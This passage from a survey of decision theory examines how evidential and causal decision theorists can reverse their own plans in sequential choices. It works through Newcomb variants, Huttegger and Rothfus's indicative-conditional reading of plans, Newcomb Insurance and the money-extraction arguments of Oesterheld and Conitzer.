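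Everitt, Leike and Hutter (2015) extend both decision theories to agents that alternate between acting and observing, and find that EDT has two natural extensions while CDT has only one. One version of EDT conditions on the next action, and the other on the agent's whole policy, a rule that assigns an action to every possible history. In the buyer example, the two versions agree if the agent is confident that she will go on to maximise desirability. She then expects to keep the contents after taking one box and to sell them after taking both, so taking one box is worth about $990,000 and taking both is worth about $601,000.

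### How news can reverse the ranking

If nature reveals something before a choice, the agent's plan has to include a response to each thing she might learn. The simplest way to express such a plan is with the material conditional, on which "if X, then Y" is false only when X is true and Y is false. Jeffrey's theory already includes "and", "or" and "not", which are enough to define this conditional.

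Suppose the agent will learn whether E is true and can then accept or decline a bonus worth 1. The problem can end in four ways:

| End state | What happens | Value | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | E is true and she declines | 0 | 0.05 |
| C | E is true and she accepts | 1 | 0.45 |
| B | E is false and she declines | 10 | 0.45 |
| D | E is false and she accepts | 11 | 0.05 |

With material conditionals, the plan "if E, then A; if not-E, then B" is true exactly when E is true and A happens, or E is false and B happens. The plan is therefore equivalent to "A or B". In general, a plan on this reading is the disjunction of its possible end states.

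Rothfus proved that EDT is not dynamically consistent on this reading. Huttegger and Rothfus explain why with a sketch of four end states, in which C is better than A and D is better than B, but "A or B" is still better than "C or D". The figures above fit their sketch. Jeffrey's averaging rule gives:

V(A or B) = (0.05 × 0 + 0.45 × 10) / 0.5 = 9

V(C or D) = (0.45 × 1 + 0.05 × 11) / 0.5 = 2

The two mixed plans, "A or D" and "C or B", are each worth 5.5, so declining in either case is the best plan by a wide margin.

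Now suppose she learns E. The desirability of E was (0.05 × 0 + 0.45 × 1) / 0.5 = 0.9. A is now worth −0.9 and C is worth 0.1, so she would rather accept. If she learns not-E instead, she subtracts its desirability, 10.1, which leaves B at −0.1 and D at 0.9, so she would again rather accept. At the start she thought it best to decline whatever she learned, but she will prefer to accept in either case.

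The reversal happens because the plans are evidence about E. The probability of E is initially 0.5, but it is 0.05 / 0.5 = 0.1 given "A or B" and 0.45 / 0.5 = 0.9 given "C or D". Not-E is worth 10 more than E whether she accepts or declines, so the plan to decline gains 10 × (0.9 − 0.1) = 8 from being stronger evidence for not-E. It loses 1 by giving up the bonus, and the net advantage of 7 is the difference between 9 and 2. Once she learns whether E is true, neither plan is evidence about it any longer. The advantage of 8 disappears but the bonus of 1 remains, so she prefers to accept.

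Newcomb's problem produces exactly these figures if the opaque box contains either 10 or nothing, the transparent box contains 1, and the predictor is 90% accurate. E is the proposition that the opaque box is empty, and accepting the bonus means taking both boxes. The only change to the standard problem is that the agent looks into the opaque box before she chooses. A causalist who thinks E has a probability of 0.5 and knows that she can't affect it values accepting at 6 and declining at 5. She will still want to accept after she has looked, so she doesn't reverse her plan in this problem, whereas the evidentialist does.

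The evidentialist has reason to pay to keep herself from reversing her plan. She would pay nearly 7 to be bound to decline rather than accept, provided that binding herself was as good a sign of not-E as declining is. She might also pay to avoid looking into the box before she chooses.

EDT can also predictably do worse than CDT in a sequence of choices. Weatherson (2024) gives such a case in *Why Ain't Evidentialists Rich?*, in reply to the argument that one-boxers' higher earnings favour EDT. He doesn't think such comparisons prove much in either direction, because for almost any two theories someone can devise a case that favours one of them.

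The evidentialist's behaviour also violates a principle in *Deference and Decision*, a forthcoming paper listed among Rothfus's publications on PhilPeople. Under this principle, you should do what you know a better-informed version of yourself would do. An evidentialist who has to choose without looking will decline the bonus, although she knows that she would accept it if she looked, whatever she saw. The paper's other principle forbids basing a decision on the value of events that are inconsistent with one's evidence. *Deference and Decision* proves that no theory can satisfy both principles if it agrees with EDT and CDT whenever those two agree.

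### The same reversal without a predictor

On the material reading, the fruit grower's plans can reverse too, so EDT's reversals are not limited to strange problems with predictors, despite what the figures for A, B, C and D might suggest.

Suppose she has decided to wait for the forecast. As before, the probability of a warning is 0.4. Leaving the fruit is worth $20,000 after a warning and $72,000 without one, while picking early guarantees $40,000. To calculate the desirability of a disjunction, she also needs probabilities for her own moves. The table compares a grower who thinks she is equally likely to make either move after each forecast with one who is 90% confident of making the better move.

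| Plan, read as a disjunction | Either move equally likely | Better move 90% likely |
|---|---|---|
| Pick early regardless | $40,000 | $40,000 |
| Leave the fruit regardless | $51,200 | $68,400 |
| Follow the forecast | $59,200 | $59,200 |
| Defy the forecast | $32,000 | $32,000 |

The first grower's figures match the original expected values. The second grower thinks the best plan is to leave the fruit whether or not she hears a warning, but if she hears one, she will want to pick early.

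Her reversal comes from what leaving the fruit indicates about the warning, not from frost or markets. Read as a disjunction, "leave the fruit regardless" is true whenever she leaves the fruit. She is very likely to pick early after a warning, so leaving the fruit is evidence that there was no warning. The probability that she gets a warning and leaves the fruit is 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.04, and the probability that she gets no warning and leaves it is 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54. Given that she leaves the fruit, the probability of a warning is only 0.04 / 0.58, or about 0.07. The plan's desirability is therefore close to $72,000, the value of leaving the fruit when no warning has come.

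The problem gets worse as she becomes more reliable. If she is 99% confident of making the better move after each forecast, leaving the fruit regardless of the forecast has a desirability of about $71,700, while following the forecast is still worth $59,200.

A single choice after a single piece of news is enough to cause this kind of reversal. In a variant of the bonus example, the agent gets the offer only if E is true. If E is false, the problem ends and she receives 10. A and C keep their values of 0 and 1 and their probabilities of 0.05 and 0.45. The plan to decline is worth (0.05 × 0 + 0.5 × 10) / 0.55, or about 9.1, and the plan to accept is worth (0.45 × 1 + 0.5 × 10) / 0.95, or about 5.7. She therefore plans to decline, but she accepts if she gets the offer. Declining looked better at the start only because she thought she was unlikely to decline an offer, which made the plan to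 decline evidence that she would not get one.

Huttegger and Rothfus think that reversals in desirability should also concern causalists. Many causalists reject V as a guide to choice but accept it as a measure of how welcome a piece of news is, and Huttegger and Rothfus consider it irrational to find plan A better news than plan B one day and worse news the next. But the grower's valuation of the news is reasonable. Suppose a friend who knew her habits heard only that she had left her fruit on the trees. He would be right to infer that there had probably been no warning, and to find the news less welcome if he then heard that there had been one. The mistake is to treat this news as equivalent to her plan.

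### Independence and strategies

Act–state independence would prevent these reversals. If the probability of E is e under every plan, then V(A or B) = e V(A) + (1 − e) V(B), and the other plans have the same weights. Replacing A with C changes the total by e(V(C) − V(A)), whatever the plan specifies for not-E. The best plan therefore contains the best response to each piece of news, and the agent will still want to carry it out when the news arrives.

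On the material reading, however, independence is a demanding condition. The probability of E given "A or B" is P(A) / (P(A) + P(B)). If this equals e, the ratio of P(A) to P(B) must be e to 1 − e. Independence of E from "A or D" requires the same ratio between P(A) and P(D), so P(B) must equal P(D). Comparing "A or B" with "C or B" in the same way shows that P(A) must equal P(C). The agent must therefore consider herself equally likely to accept or decline, both after E and after not-E. If she thinks either option more likely in either case, the condition fails, even when E is a fact about the weather.

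A better condition needs to represent plans differently. We can identify a plan with the proposition that the agent has a certain strategy, rather than with the end states the plan could lead to. A strategy is a rule that assigns a move to each thing she might learn. Independence then requires only that her having any particular strategy is no evidence about E.

The grower who is 90% reliable can easily meet this condition. Suppose she gives probability 0.81 to following the forecast, 0.09 to leaving the fruit regardless, 0.09 to picking early regardless and 0.01 to defying the forecast, and that none of these strategies is evidence about the forecast. She is then 90% likely to make the better move in either case, as before. But leaving the fruit regardless is now worth 0.4 × $20,000 + 0.6 × $72,000 = $51,200, and she prefers to follow the forecast both before and after she hears it. The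 disjunction was misleading because it was true in too many cases. She leaves the fruit with probability 0.58, but 0.486 of this comes from cases where she follows the forecast and hears no warning, and in those cases she would have picked early if she had heard one.

Huttegger and Rothfus distinguish plans from strategies because a strategy, in game theory, also specifies moves at nodes that the player's own earlier moves rule out. They suggest that subjunctive conditionals ("if I were to learn this, I would do that") may be important for describing strategies, but leave the connection to future research. In the examples here, the agent makes no earlier move that could rule out a node, so plans and strategies list the same moves. But a strategy includes what she would do after news she never receives, and the disjunction leaves this out.

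Because it leaves this out, the disjunction can't distinguish between two different agents who both fit the table for A, B, C and D. One agent faces the predictor. She thinks she is equally likely to have the strategy of always declining or always accepting, and the probability of E is 0.1 given the first and 0.9 given the second. The other agent's strategy is no evidence about E. She gives a probability of 0.9 to accepting after E, and the same to declining after not-E. Both agents give A and D a probability of 0.05 and B and C a probability of 0.45.

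On the material reading, both agents prefer the plan to decline but later reverse it. If we represent plans as strategies, the second agent doesn't reverse her plan. For her, always accepting is worth 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 11 = 6, always declining is worth 5, and the mixed strategies are worth 5.5 each, so she plans to accept and still wants to when the time comes.

The first agent still reverses. Always declining is worth 9 to her and always accepting is worth 2, because her strategy is evidence about what the predictor did. Once she looks into the box, that evidence no longer matters and she wants the bonus. Evaluating strategies therefore removes the reversals that arise only because the agent can predict her own behaviour, but EDT remains inconsistent in problems like this one, where act–state independence fails. To be consistent here too, an evidentialist has to stop counting a plan as evidence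 about the news it is conditional on. Reading the plan's "if" as an indicative conditional of the kind Richard Bradley describes has this effect.

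## Reading contingency plans as indicative conditionals

Huttegger and Rothfus remove EDT's reversals by changing only the proposition that a plan expresses. They exclude no decision trees and keep the rule to maximise desirability. Rothfus uses the neutral name "planning conditional" for the "if" in a plan, and Huttegger and Rothfus argue for reading it as an indicative conditional.

### Three readings of a job offer

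An indicative conditional supposes that something is true as a matter of fact, while a subjunctive conditional concerns what would happen if it were true. Huttegger and Rothfus illustrate the difference with a woman who has very low self-esteem and is confident that a prestigious law firm will not offer her a job. If she learned that the firm had offered her one, she would conclude that the job was probably less grand than she had supposed, and not worth accepting.

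Suppose she is 90% sure that the job is grand. She thinks she has a 1% chance of an offer if it is grand and a 50% chance if it is poor. Accepting a grand job is worth 10 to her, accepting a poor one −10, and declining 0.

On the indicative reading, she evaluates "if they offer, I accept" by supposing that the offer has in fact arrived. The probability that the job is grand is then 0.009 / 0.059, or about 0.15, so accepting is worth about −7. On the subjunctive reading, she imagines the firm making an offer but keeps her current probability of 0.9 that the job is grand, so accepting is worth 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 10 = 8. The material conditional is true whenever no offer comes, which she thinks is 94% likely, so its desirability depends heavily on how desirable she finds getting no offer.

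Huttegger and Rothfus favour the indicative reading because a plan settles how to respond to evidence that an agent might actually receive, and she can't respond to evidence in a world she doesn't inhabit. The example supports this reading, since someone who planned to accept because of the subjunctive conditional would change her mind as soon as the offer came.

This choice does not commit them to EDT. *Decision and Tenable Conditionals* (Fusco 2024) quotes David Lewis's observation that indicatives such as "if I take one box I will be a millionaire" persuade one-boxers, while counterfactuals persuade two-boxers. The antecedent of Lewis's conditionals is an act, whereas the antecedent of a planning conditional is a piece of news. A causalist can therefore read the "if" in a plan indicatively and still evaluate the whole plan by asking what would happen if she carried it out.

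### The Indicative Property and Additivity

Huttegger and Rothfus do not need a full theory of indicative conditionals. They take two conditions from Richard Bradley's work and call any conditional that satisfies both a Bradley indicative. Let X → Y stand for "if X, then Y". The Indicative Property is:

V(X → Y) ≥ V(X → Z) if and only if V(X and Y) ≥ V(X and Z)

An agent who prefers Y to Z, supposing X in both cases, must therefore prefer the plan "do Y if X" to the plan "do Z if X".

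Additivity applies when exactly one of X₁, …, Xₙ is true:

V((X₁ → Y₁) and … and (Xₙ → Yₙ)) = V(X₁ → Y₁) + … + V(Xₙ → Yₙ)

The idea is that each conditional concerns only its own contingency, so the agent can evaluate the conditionals separately and add their desirabilities. This requires a scale on which a tautology, which conveys no news, has a desirability of 0.

*A Unified Bayesian Decision Theory* (Bradley 2006) gives a formula that satisfies both conditions. The desirability of X → Y is P(X) × [V(X and Y) − V(X)]. Together with Additivity, this makes the desirability of a plan equal to the sum of P(Xᵢ) × V(Xᵢ and Yᵢ) over everything the agent might learn. Because the weights P(Xᵢ) are the same for every plan, the fruit grower's plans keep their original expected values, however sure she is that she would pick early after a warning. She therefore no longer reverses her plan.

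The weights stay fixed because a conditional of this kind provides no evidence about its antecedent. Bradley's theory includes Adams' Thesis, under which the probability of "if X, then Y" is P(Y | X). If X is true, the conditional is true exactly when Y is, so its probability given X is also P(Y | X). Learning X therefore does not change the conditional's probability. Evidential relevance is symmetric, so learning the conditional does not change the probability of X either.

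### The consistency proof

According to Huttegger and Rothfus's Proposition 2, desirability maximisation is dynamically consistent if the planning conditional is a Bradley indicative. To prove it, let p be a best plan at node n, and let n′ be a node that p could lead to next. It is enough to show that the continuation of p is best at n′, because the same argument then applies at each later node.

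If n is a choice node, the result follows from the lemma that choices never change the ranking of plans. If n is a natural node with next nodes n₁, …, n_k, then p is a conjunction of conditionals S(nᵢ) → p(nᵢ), one for each thing the agent might learn. Let r be any other plan available at n.

1. V_n(p) = V_n(S(n₁) → p(n₁)) + … + V_n(S(n_k) → p(n_k)). This is Additivity.
2. V_n(S(nᵢ) → p(nᵢ)) ≥ V_n(S(nᵢ) → r(nᵢ)) for every i. If this failed for some i, the agent could take p and replace its response to S(nᵢ) with the response from r. By Additivity the new plan would be better than p, but p is a best plan.
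3. V_n(S(nᵢ) and p(nᵢ)) ≥ V_n(S(nᵢ) and r(nᵢ)). This follows from line 2 by the Indicative Property.
4. V_n(S(nᵢ) and p(nᵢ)) − V_n(S(nᵢ)) ≥ V_n(S(nᵢ) and r(nᵢ)) − V_n(S(nᵢ)). The same number comes off both sides.
5. V_nᵢ(p(nᵢ)) ≥ V_nᵢ(r(nᵢ)). By the rule for updating desirabilities, the two sides of line 4 are the desirabilities of the continuations once the agent has learned S(nᵢ).

The continuation of p is therefore at least as good as any alternative, whichever node she reaches. The proof holds for any tree, whatever the agent's acts are evidence about.

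With a material conditional, the step to line 3 fails. On the material reading, in the earlier example of a bonus worth 1, "if E, decline" has a desirability of about 9.2 and "if E, accept" about 5.8, although E is worth more with the bonus than without it. Huttegger and Rothfus add that neither of their two conditions alone is enough for consistency.

### A partial converse

Preference stability is the stronger condition that also covers plans the agent does not intend to follow. By Proposition 3, an agent is liable to violate this condition if her desirabilities violate the left-to-right half of the Indicative Property.

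Suppose that Y and Z exclude each other, as two moves at the same node always do, and that V(X → Y) ≥ V(X → Z), although V(X and Z) > V(X and Y). Huttegger and Rothfus construct a tree in which the agent first learns whether X is true. If it is false, the problem ends. If it is true, she can choose Y, Z or neither. At the start she ranks the plan "if X, Y" at least as high as "if X, Z". When she learns X, she subtracts V(X) from the values of "X and Y" and "X and Z", so she now prefers Z. The bonus offered only if E is true produced a reversal of this kind.

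Preference stability is, however, too strong as a general requirement. The grower rightly ranks leaving the fruit regardless ($51,200) above picking early regardless ($40,000), and she rightly reverses that ranking after a warning. She therefore violates the condition even though she is an ordinary expected utility maximiser. The condition is reasonable if it covers only plans that differ solely in what to do from the later node onwards. Proposition 3 still holds under this restriction, because the two plans in its proof differ only in what to do after X. An agent whose planning conditionals are Bradley indicatives also satisfies the restricted condition, since Additivity cancels whatever the two plans have in common.

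The converse also depends on which trees the agent might face. Huttegger and Rothfus allow any tree whose branches partition the possibilities. If the class of trees were restricted to exclude the one they construct, an agent could violate the Indicative Property without ever reversing a preference.

### Newcomb's problem with both boxes transparent

The repair has its most striking effect in a version of Newcomb's problem where the agent sees what is in both boxes before she chooses. Greene (2018), in *Success-First Decision Theories*, traces this version to Gibbard and Harper. In the formulation in *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (2023), the million is there if and only if the predictor expected the agent to take one box on seeing it.

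Suppose the predictor is 99% accurate about this, and the agent thinks it 50% likely that she would take one box on seeing the million. She then assigns probability 0.5 to the million being there. The table compares the desirability of having each strategy with that of the corresponding plan on the indicative reading.

| If she sees the million | If she sees an empty box | Desirability of having the strategy | Desirability on the indicative reading |
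|---|---|---|---|
| take one box | take one box | $990,000 | $500,000 |
| take one box | take both | $990,010 | $500,500 |
| take both | take one box | $10,010 | $500,500 |
| take both | take both | $11,000 | $501,000 |

If she ranks strategies by how good it would be to learn that she has them, she plans to leave the $1,000 behind if she sees the million and then reverses the plan, as in the earlier version with smaller prizes. On the indicative reading, she plans to take both boxes from the start. Huttegger and Rothfus do not discuss this problem, but this plan follows from their two conditions. Taking both boxes is worth $1,000 more whatever she sees, so by the Indicative Property it is the better response to each observation, and by Additivity the plan that combines these responses is best.

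The evidentialist becomes consistent by giving up the plan that was better news. Learning that she had the strategy in the second row would be worth $979,010 more to her than learning that she would always take both boxes, but this difference no longer counts in the plan's favour. The indicative reading changes only what she approves beforehand, so it does not make her richer. Greene notes that evidentialists and causalists both tend to end up poor in this problem, because both take the extra $1,000 when they see the million.

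She may still pay to commit herself. According to *Functional Decision Theory* (2017), agents who follow either theory would commit in advance to one-boxing if they knew they would face the transparent problem. Suppose she can do so before she looks, and that binding herself is as strong evidence of the million as the one-boxing strategy is. Being bound to take one box is then worth $990,000. If she is sure she would otherwise take both, remaining free is worth about $11,000, so she would pay up to $979,000 to be bound.

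This does not make her dynamically inconsistent, because she chooses to bind herself before the news arrives, and she still treats her choices as evidence. But one of Huttegger and Rothfus's complaints about inconsistent agents was that they pay to commit themselves, and a consistent evidentialist does the same here.

### Is the indicative reading independently motivated?

Both conditions appear in Bradley's 2006 paper, fifteen years before Huttegger and Rothfus applied them to planning. Bradley wanted a single theory that would include Savage's and Jeffrey's as special cases, and did not design the conditions to make EDT consistent. He treated Savage's acts as conjunctions of conditionals of the form "if this state obtains, that consequence follows". The law-firm example and the grower's misleading disjunctions give further reasons for the indicative reading.

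The result is also less surprising given where the conditions come from. Bradley proves that, given his other axioms for desirability, Additivity and his formula for single conditionals are together equivalent to a version of Savage's expected utility rule. An evidentialist who adopts the formula therefore evaluates her responses to news with fixed probabilities, as Savage would, even when her strategy is evidence about that news. She lets probabilities vary with her acts only when she evaluates choices she makes before the news arrives.

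She may reasonably ask why she should ignore evidence in one place that she uses in the other. In *A representation theorem for a decision theory with conditionals*, Bradley understands a preference between two sentences as a preference for receiving the news they convey. On the indicative reading, "if the million is there, I will take one box" is not news about the agent's strategy in the transparent problem, and so not news about the prediction, although it sounds like it. The agent in the table thinks it only 50% likely that she has a strategy of taking one box on seeing the million. But she thinks it 99% likely that, if the million is there, she will take one box, because the million is rarely there unless she has that strategy. The law-firm example doesn't show that she should rank the conditionals rather than the strategies.

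Additivity can also be disputed as a requirement on values. In *Counterfactual Desirability*, Stefánsson and Bradley (2017) argue that what could have happened often affects how desirable an actual outcome is. Winning nothing may be worse for someone who could have had a sure $2,400, which is one explanation of the Allais preferences. Such a person cannot evaluate each branch of a plan separately. Stefánsson and Bradley show that she can still maximise desirability, so Additivity does not follow from EDT itself. A consistency proof that assumes Additivity will not persuade someone who rejects it. Bradley and Stefánsson note in *Fairness, Ambiguity and Dynamic Consistency* that charges of dynamic inconsistency have been prominent in debates over this kind of preference.

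The indicative reading inherits some difficulties from the theory of conditionals. Lewis and others proved that Adams' Thesis conflicts with the assumption that conditionals have ordinary probabilities. Bradley responded in 2006 by questioning whether conditionals obey standard Boolean logic. He later represented propositions as sets of ordered sets of possible worlds, so that facts about merely supposed worlds can make a conditional true. Alan Hájek objects that there are far fewer such facts than the theory needs.

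Learning raises a separate problem. *Dutch Books, Indicative Conditionals, Rational Updating* describes someone who assigns probability 1/3 to "if the die landed low, it landed on 2" and becomes certain of it when she learns that the number is even. These natural judgements seem to expose her to a Dutch book. The problem could matter in trees with several rounds of news. In those trees, the rest of a plan itself contains conditionals, and line 5 of the proof assumes that the agent updates the desirabilities of those conditionals by conditionalisation.

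Huttegger and Rothfus leave open which kind of conditional people use in planning, and which conditions are both necessary and sufficient for dynamic consistency. Bradley (2022), in *Attitudes, deliberation and decisions*, welcomes their result and asks what the corresponding conditions would be for CDT, which he has come to accept. This is difficult because causalists have no agreed account of the causal expected utility of a conjunction of conditionals. He suggests averaging the causal expected utilities of the acts in the plan, weighted by the probability of the news that would lead to each. In the transparent Newcomb problem, this average gives the same figures as the indicative reading, because EDT and CDT recommend the same act once the agent has seen the boxes.

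## When causal decision theory reverses its plans

Reading a plan's "if" as an indicative conditional cannot make CDT dynamically consistent, because a causalist can also reverse plans that contain no "if". Ahmed's main example comes from his book *Evidence, Decision and Causality* (2014), a defence of EDT. The agent makes two choices in a row with no news between them, so each of her plans is just a conjunction of two acts.

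### Newcomb Insurance

The agent first chooses between taking an opaque box alone and taking it together with a transparent box, which is empty. A reliable predictor has put $100 in the opaque box if it predicted one-boxing and nothing if it predicted two-boxing. Before opening the opaque box, the agent must bet on whether the prediction was correct. A bet on "accurate" wins $25 if it was correct and loses $75 if it was wrong. A bet on "inaccurate" wins $75 if the prediction was wrong and loses $25 if it was correct.

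Ahmed calls this problem Newcomb Insurance. The table gives the agent's total winnings, as Schwarz sets them out in *Dynamic Causal Decision Theory (EDC, ch.s 7 and 8)*.

| Plan | Predictor forecast one-boxing | Predictor forecast two-boxing |
|---|---|---|
| Take one box, bet "accurate" | $125 | −$75 |
| Take one box, bet "inaccurate" | $75 | $75 |
| Take both boxes, bet "accurate" | $25 | $25 |
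| Take both boxes, bet "inaccurate" | $175 | −$25 |

The transparent box is empty, so she gets the same amount from the boxes whether she takes one or both. Her first choice matters only because it determines which forecast counts as correct.

Let q be the agent's probability that the forecast was one-boxing. No plan can affect the forecast, so a causalist uses the same q to evaluate all four:

U(one box, "accurate") = 125q − 75(1 − q) = 200q − 75

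U(one box, "inaccurate") = 75

U(both boxes, "accurate") = 25

U(both boxes, "inaccurate") = 175q − 25(1 − q) = 200q − 25

The best plan always includes a bet on "inaccurate". Along with that bet, it is best to take one box if q is below 1/2 and both boxes if q is above 1/2. The two plans tie when q is exactly 1/2.

Each plan with a bet on "accurate" pays $50 less, in both columns, than the plan that makes the opposite choice at both stages. For example, taking one box and betting "accurate" is a bet that the forecast was one-boxing, with $25 to win and $75 to lose, while taking both boxes and betting "inaccurate" is the same bet with $75 to win and $25 to lose.

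Suppose the predictor is 99% accurate and the agent has just made her first choice. She conditionalises on that choice and becomes 99% confident that the predictor foresaw it. A bet on "accurate" is now worth 0.99 × $25 − 0.01 × $75 = $24, and a bet on "inaccurate" is worth −$24. She bets "accurate" whether she took one box or both, and would do so with any predictor more than 75% accurate.

Whichever plan was best at the start, continuing it is no longer acceptable after the first step. A causalist who ranks the four plans by a fixed q is therefore dynamically inconsistent in Huttegger and Rothfus's sense.

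Some causalists would deny that any of these plans was ever acceptable. If the agent settles on taking both boxes, she should expect that the predictor forecast this, and then taking one box and betting "inaccurate" looks better. If she settles on taking one box, the plan with both boxes looks better. Schwarz notes that if CDT approves only plans that still look best once the agent has settled on them, it approves none of the four, so she has no approved plan to abandon. He calls this a lucky coincidence, because on the version of CDT he prefers, her plan and her acts again fail to match if she also has the option of tossing a coin.

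### Why the evidentialist does not reverse

An evidentialist evaluates each plan with the probabilities she would have if she followed it. With a 99% accurate predictor, and a bet that is no further evidence about the forecast, she calculates:

V(one box, "accurate") = 0.99 × $125 − 0.01 × $75 = $123

V(one box, "inaccurate") = $75

V(both boxes, "accurate") = $25

V(both boxes, "inaccurate") = 0.01 × $175 − 0.99 × $25 = −$23

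She plans to take one box and bet "accurate". Once she has taken the box, "accurate" is still $48 better than "inaccurate", so she carries out her plan. If the predictor were less than 75% accurate, her best plan would be to take one box and bet "inaccurate", and she would carry that out too.

This is what Rothfus's lemma about choice nodes predicts. In Newcomb Insurance, the agent makes both choices before observing anything about the world, so the problem belongs to the class of trees in which EDT is consistent. CDT can still be inconsistent in this class, since the causalist reverses her plan after learning only what she has done.

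The cause is a change in the probabilities she uses. Take two plans, p and p′, that begin with the same act A. Before acting, a causalist measures the advantage of p over p′ with her unconditional probabilities:

Σ P(K) [u(p, K) − u(p′, K)]

After performing A, she has conditionalised on it, and the advantage becomes:

Σ P(K | A) [u(p, K) − u(p′, K)]

The two sums can have opposite signs if A is evidence about K. For an agent who takes both boxes, betting "inaccurate" pays $150 more than betting "accurate" if the forecast was one-boxing and $50 less if it was two-boxing. Suppose q, her probability that the forecast was one-boxing, is 0.6 at the start. The expected advantage of betting "inaccurate" is then 0.6 × $150 − 0.4 × $50 = $70. After she takes both boxes, that probability falls to 0.01, and the advantage becomes 0.01 × $150 − 0.99 × $50 = −$48.

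The causalist reverses her plan because she first ignores the evidence that her act provides and then has to use it. The evidentialist uses P(K | A) both times in this problem. She instead reverses her plans when she can look into the opaque box before choosing, because she then stops using evidence that she used at the start.

Abram Demski's post *Dutch-Booking CDT*, which he later replaced with a revised argument, isolates this change by offering an agent one bet as part of her act and another immediately afterwards. She must stay in Damascus or flee, and Death, who reliably predicts her choice, is waiting where he expects her to be. If she is a causalist and thinks each prediction equally likely, she calculates a 50% chance of survival for either act. With her act, she can give up 1 unit of utility for a bet that returns 3 if she survives. She expects to gain 0.5 from this bet, so she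 accepts. Once she has acted, she thinks she will almost certainly die, so she accepts 0.5 in return for giving up 3 if she survives. The 3 she would gain from the first bet and the 3 she would lose on the second cancel, so she loses 0.5 whether she lives or dies.

She can foresee the second trade, but this doesn't deter her from making the first. She will get the second offer whether or not she makes the first trade, so the first trade still looks like a gain of 0.5.

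### What the reversal costs

In Newcomb Insurance, a sophisticated causalist foresees that she will bet "accurate" whatever she does first. She therefore compares 200q − 75 for taking one box with 25 for taking both, and takes one box if q is above 1/2 and both if it is below. Either way, another plan would have paid her $50 more, whatever the forecast was. If she takes both boxes, for instance, she is certain to get $25, but she could have guaranteed herself $75 by taking one box and betting "inaccurate".

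Ahmed uses this result against the usual argument for two-boxing, which is that taking both boxes leaves you $1,000 better off whatever was predicted. This argument relies on the principle that you shouldn't choose an option if you know that some identifiable alternative would make you better off. Ahmed thinks that whatever supports this principle for single choices supports it equally for sequences of choices. Causalists violate the principle for sequences in Newcomb Insurance, so in his view they have no right to use the single-choice version against one-boxers.

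Reversing a plan does not always make the agent poorer. Suppose q is 0.4 and she chooses myopically, starting on whichever plan looks best. She takes one box, intending to bet "inaccurate" for a guaranteed $75. She then changes her mind and bets "accurate", which gives her a 99% chance of $125. If she has made a mistake, it is reversing her judgement about the bet although she had foreseen everything that happened.

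Ahmed also describes a related case, Psycho Insurance, in which the causalist ends up with a guaranteed loss. Pressing a button costs the agent $1 if the predictor forecast that she would press it and pays her $1 otherwise. She can then bet that the forecast was accurate, winning $0.50 if it was and losing $1.50 if it wasn't. As in Newcomb Insurance, she foresees that she will bet on accuracy. Pressing and betting loses $0.50 whatever the forecast. Betting without pressing loses $1.50 if the predictor expected her to press and gains $0.50 otherwise. So if she thinks it more than 50% likely that the predictor expected her to press, she presses, bets and loses $0.50, although she could have kept her money by doing neither.

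Schwarz, in *A dutch book against CDT?*, replies that her probability should not stay above 50% while she deliberates. As she becomes convinced that she won't press, she should also become convinced that the predictor expected this. Under his preferred version of CDT, she then leaves the button alone and takes the bet, for an expected gain. This is a good answer for that version, but an agent who acts on the probabilities she starts with can still lose $0.50.

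### Paying to avoid one's own later choice

A causalist can also treat an act differently before and after it becomes her present choice. In *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists*, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021) use this difference to construct a sure loss. They begin with a single decision called Adversarial Offer. A seller offers two boxes at $1 each, and the buyer may buy one or neither. The seller has put $3 in each box she predicted he would not buy, and her predictions are 75% accurate.

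Whichever box the buyer chooses has only a 25% chance of containing the $3, so buying loses him $0.25 on average, and an evidentialist buys nothing. A causalist treats the prediction as already fixed and relies on his probabilities for what it was. Since he can buy at most one box, the seller must have filled at least one, so his probabilities for the two boxes being full add up to at least 1. He therefore thinks at least one box is at least 50% likely to be full. Buying that box has a causal expected utility of at least 0.5 × $3 − $1 = $0.50, so he buys it.

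Oesterheld and Conitzer then add an earlier choice. The seller made her prediction on Sunday and will offer the boxes on Tuesday. On Monday, she lets the buyer pay $0.20 to avoid Tuesday's offer. He knows that he would buy a box on Tuesday, and on Monday he forecasts that purchase as he would any other event. He expects to lose $0.25 if he declines, so he pays the $0.20. He could have kept his money by refusing both offers.

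Oesterheld and Conitzer show that the seller only needs to be more than 50% accurate if she adjusts the prize. At 55% accuracy, for example, she can set the prize at $2.10. The causalist still buys, because he thinks some box has at least a 50% chance of containing the prize, but his average return is only 0.45 × $2.10, or about $0.95.

If the buyer ranks complete plans on Monday with fixed probabilities, his best plan is to refuse the seller's offer that day and then buy the box that is more likely to be full. Refusing tells him nothing about Sunday's prediction, so he would still approve of that purchase on Tuesday. Unlike in Newcomb Insurance, he therefore satisfies the standard condition that an acceptable plan must have an acceptable continuation. But he fails Schwarz's DC1, under which each act in a choosable plan should be a rational choice when its turn comes. His plan begins with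 refusing the offer, and he rejects that act when he evaluates it on its own.

Tuesday's decision may be to blame. Oesterheld and Conitzer note that an agent who followed EDT on Monday would pay too, if she knew she would follow CDT on Tuesday. They also imagine that the buyer's wife, who shares his bank account, makes Monday's decision for him. Given that he is going to buy a box, it seems sensible for her to pay $0.20 to prevent an average loss of $0.25.

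They nevertheless consider this inconsistency more troubling than the familiar ones. Before the predictor in Newcomb's problem examines her, a causalist would pay to commit herself to one-boxing, but afterwards she would take both boxes. She can explain the change by pointing to her loss of causal influence over the prediction. An evidentialist facing transparent boxes can point to having seen what was in them. But between Monday and Tuesday, the only change is that buying a box has become the agent's present option.

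Schwarz, in *More troublesome sequential choices*, again objects to using probabilities from before deliberation. Someone who has settled on a box should expect it to be empty, so he cannot rationally settle on buying it. Schwarz thinks the buyer should remain undecided. If the seller cannot foresee how the buyer's indecision will end, the buyer can expect a profit on Tuesday and should keep his $0.20.

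### Paying to swap

Gallow, in *Escaping the Cycle*, has an example that relies on a weaker form of CDT. There are three boxes, A, B and C, and a predictor has forecast which one the agent will end up with:

| Box | Predictor forecast A | Predictor forecast B | Predictor forecast C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $0 | −$100 | $100 |
| B | $100 | $0 | −$100 |
| C | −$100 | $100 | $0 |

Whichever box she ends up with, there is an 80% chance that the predictor forecast it and a 10% chance for each of the others. After she picks a box, she can pay an assistant $60 to swap A for B, B for C, or C for A.

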